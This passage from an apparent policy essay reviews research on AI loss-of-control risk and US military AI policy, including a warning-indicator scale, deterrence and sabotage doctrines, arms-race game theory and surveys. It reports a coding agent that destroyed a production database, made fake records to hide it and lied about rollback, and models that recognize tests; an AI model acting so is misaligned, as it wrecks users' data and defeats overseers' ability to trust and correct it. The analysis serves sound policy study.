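Officials can accept most of this without changing their minds about China, because they already believe in testing equipment before troops depend on it. It is harder to show that they have adopted it. CNAS ties its list to three sections of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, but the act became law three months before the paper was published, so the paper can't have led to them. The sections require the Pentagon to develop standard assessments of AI models and create its committee on advanced AI, and require intelligence agencies to set testing standards before they buy models.

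President Trump's later memorandum, from June 2026, directs agencies to prioritize research on steerable and controllable AI. The administration's 2025 AI plan had already recommended investing in AI control and robustness, as CNAS points out, so the memorandum is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem. The Pentagon's AI office also has an entry for alignment in its lexicon, which covers whether models represent human preferences or values, but no Pentagon program appears to have publicly reported changing a system because of an alignment test.

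### A threat alongside China and terrorism

In February 2026, before they surveyed practitioners, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tried to present loss of control in a form that intelligence officers would recognize. They borrowed "indications and warning," a method that US intelligence developed after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and troop buildups. Analysts list indicators, the developments they would expect before an attack, and then look for indications, evidence that those developments are happening.

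For AI, they propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only looked right in training, and gradual drift in behavior. They want governments and companies to keep watching for these and to agree on responses before the danger becomes acute. A scale shows how serious the situation is:

| Level | Main signs |
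|---|---|
| 0 | No warning behavior in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Warning behavior only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behavior |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

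The scale is hard to apply even to the first case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, a coding agent that wiped a production database in 2025. The agent also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible. They link this kind of behavior to three indicators. Having three indicators is a sign of Level 4, as are concealment and measurable harm, but they also call the event isolated, which is a sign of Level 2.

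The researchers take no position on the current level, which they consider outside their scope. That choice is defensible in research, but officials used to warning systems will expect a warning level.

They also overstate how far the idea has spread. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that named loss of control as something the Department of Energy might have to evaluate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that this shows policymakers now view it as a genuine national security concern, but the bill is evidence only of the two senators' views. Respondents to their later survey still saw no government process for acting on such warning signs, months after IST had published its framework.

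Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. They argue that defense planners overlook a threat by preparing only for human opponents. An AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power might be indifferent to sanctions or retaliation, so the United States might have no way to deter it.

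Some safety advocates want three preparations for rogue AI. Researchers would study it in realistic conditions on a computer with no outside connections. The government would keep its methods for detecting rogue AI more secret, because developers now train models on public discussions of such methods. Response teams would have equipment in place before an emergency. Players in RAND's game wanted similar preparations after they encountered rogue agents.

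But most of the paper is about rivals who use AI to make military breakthroughs. Generous and colleagues list what the national laboratories can do now: communicate more clearly, set up a large AI computing facility for defense science, and use more AI in everyday work. An official could adopt the whole list and greatly expand the use of AI without creating a response team. They acknowledge that the laboratories have "not been effective in warning" that current defense plans may fail in an era of powerful AI.

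Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely more on what security officials already believe. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly headed Google and chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They name rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as threats.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments have reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control the result. A rival that keeps control could dominate every other state, and one that loses control puts every other state in danger anyway. Because each government knows that others have reason to sabotage such a project, it has reason not to start one. The researchers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured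 destruction.

Some safety advocates ask officials to prepare cyberattacks on rivals' AI projects, explain in advance how they would escalate, put large data centers far from cities, and track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists. Someone who considers China the greatest threat can agree to all of this, because they can see a Chinese loss of control as another danger from China. American officials find it harder to accept that China would have the same reason to sabotage an American project.

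Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who dread falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. The researchers would prefer a limit near the three in a million that Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test. A 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times higher. Practitioners in the 2026 survey were far from agreeing on a limit.

Sabotage could also cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. The suggested methods include poisoning a rival's training data and corrupting its model, and a rival that didn't notice might deploy the damaged system. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs also fail unpredictably without sabotage, which gives saboteurs cover. Such failures could also lead a government to blame an enemy for its own accident. No government appears to have announced a sabotage doctrine, and if intelligence agencies are secretly preparing such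 attacks, ordinary rivalry would be enough to explain it.

### Why winning the race might not help

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. These are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would then have good reason to attack the US project before it succeeded. If the rival could steal the research instead, the US lead would shrink, but tighter security against theft would make an attack more likely.

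AI would also be hardest to control under these assumptions. For one country to gain a decisive advantage before others caught up, AI would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. A system able to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. Even if the few people in charge kept control of it, they would have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

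A country might still race out of fear. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, with results it considers just as bad. It builds because 10 percent is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10 percent would make holding back the better choice.

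They call this a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then better when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > 1/9, or about 11 percent

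On these numbers even a shaky agreement would be enough, which supports their claim that verification doesn't have to be perfect. Other numbers give very different answers:

| Assumption | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's numbers | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9, not 2 | 50% |
| Being left behind is worth −10, not 0 | 58% |
| Racing alone is worth 11, not 2 | No level is enough |

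An official who thinks loss of control is unlikely will see a large benefit in racing alone, and one who fears China above all will see being left behind as a disaster. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. This lets them avoid arguing about forecasts, but it omits an estimate that an official's answer may depend on.

Katzke and Futerman call for a verified agreement between the United States and China not to develop superintelligence, while both countries continue to compete in other kinds of AI. They expect the necessary data centers to be too large to hide, but acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke China, but they expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. Katzke and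 Futerman's argument implies that leaders may keep to a treaty without that threat if they all fear the race itself.

There is no sign that US policymakers are adopting this argument. In November 2024, a month before Katzke and Futerman wrote, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The 2025 workshop in Ottawa produced a recommendation closer to theirs, though not everyone there necessarily agreed with it. The argument also leaves out much of what defense officials do. Hegseth's strategy is mostly about fielding today's models quickly, and Katzke and Futerman don't address that competition, so someone could accept their whole argument and still put a new model into service within 30 days of its release.

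### The charge of co-option

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West say they think this kind of advocacy can do harm. They think talk of an arms race and of existential risk has allowed AI developers to replace established safety engineering with weaker methods of their own. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

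In traditional safety engineering, society decides how much risk it will tolerate from a particular use, and engineers must show that a system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. One widely used scale has four levels for safety functions. A function at the lowest level may fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level may fail no more than 0.01 percent of the time.

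AI companies, by contrast, set goals such as models that don't cause "large-scale catastrophe," without giving a number or naming a specific use. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that companies have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" and given them looser meanings. A military buyer who sees the term may assume that a model meets a standard that it doesn't. Khlaaf and Myers West want the military to keep its existing standards and its test and evaluation process, and they want democratic bodies, not technologists, to set the limits.

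The Pentagon's record supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about arms-race talk, since Hegseth's strategy treats testing as a possible obstacle to speed. Their complaint about existential risk has less support. Hegseth's stated reasons for cutting the testing office had nothing to do with AI safety research. Khlaaf and Myers West show that companies have redefined terms, but not that a weapons program dropped a standard as a result.

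The documents these critics might object to are also mixed. CNAS accepts a "risk tolerance befitting this urgency," the kind of concession the critics warn about. But most of its recommendations would add to existing tests, and like the critics, it wants those tests to reproduce military conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential, but favor a limit for loss of control that is stricter than anything on the four-level scale.

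Traditional tests are necessary but probably not sufficient, because some AI models, unlike a radar, can apparently recognize a test and change their behavior. Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed worries about AI acting on its own as speculative, but those worries have been harder to dismiss since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It would make sense to keep the old standards as a minimum and add tests for misalignment.

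Nobody can yet calculate how often a neural network will fail in unfamiliar conditions, so strictly applying the old thresholds would keep many AI systems out of weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West appear ready to accept that result, but the Pentagon's current leaders are not.

### When people who see more risk support military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that people who fear AI want more of it in the military, the reverse of what advocates often assume. The finding comes from a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

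After adjusting for respondents' other views, each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived AI risk went with 0.10 points more support, although the researchers had predicted less support. The effect is small. The expected gap in support between two otherwise similar people at opposite ends of the risk scale is 0.6 points, compared with 2.7 points for perceived benefits.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents reason as states do in a security dilemma, where each side arms because it fears the other's weapons. If AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and rivals are already building it, going without it may seem more dangerous than having it. A simpler explanation they offer is that people who call AI risky mostly mean that it is important. Because their survey took place at a single point in time, it can't show which explanation is right.

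Some of this correlation could also come from people who agree with most statements or choose high numbers on every scale, since they would appear both to fear AI and to support its military use. People with more confidence in international rules also supported military AI more, again contrary to the researchers' prediction, and the questions about those rules were also worded so that higher answers always meant more confidence.

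The result may not hold for professionals. The risk scale combined job losses, voter manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity, so it is a poor measure of concern about a misaligned targeting system. Officers know more about particular weapons and may have to answer for it when those weapons fail. The officers in Lushenko's experiment didn't trust AI more when a rival had it, which is weak evidence against the security-dilemma reading.

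IST could check this by comparing each practitioner's estimate of loss of control with their preference for speed or safety, using answers it already has. Until someone does, advocates shouldn't assume that frightening officials will make them cautious. They also shouldn't assume that it will backfire, because a correlation doesn't show how a warning affects the person who hears it.

### What to ask for first

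In the 2026 survey, 74 percent of practitioners rated test and evaluation effective, and they rated international coordination lowest, which suggests that advocates should ask for testing first. Most of the same sample wanted arms control agreements, so the low rating may reflect doubt that they would work rather than opposition. No one has tested whether officials are more likely to act when advocates start with testing. Advocates would also have to specify the tests, because an agency could satisfy a vague request with a test that the model recognizes as a test.

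Asking for bans on specific acts also seems more promising than asking for general caution. Practitioners split almost evenly between speed and safety, but large majorities backed several specific bans, and nuclear launch rules offer a precedent. Similarly, in the nine-country survey, moral opposition to machines that kill on their own had almost no relation to support for military AI overall, but it clearly predicted less support for the fully autonomous defense system. A campaign against killer robots may therefore do little to limit planning software. No one has tested whether a narrow ban makes officials more careful elsewhere or lets them feel they have dealt with the problem.

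Exercises have a more modest record. They exposed gaps in players' knowledge and in the government's tools, but neither IST nor RAND appears to have measured whether players later ranked the dangers differently or changed what they did in their jobs.

To compare the advocates' three arguments, researchers could randomly assign officials to read a one-page version of one of them or a neutral page about AI, then ask whether they would delay a system for more testing. With 111 people in four groups, two groups would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the study would need many more officials to detect a modest effect. The researchers would also have to check months later whether any of the officials had changed a test plan or a contract.
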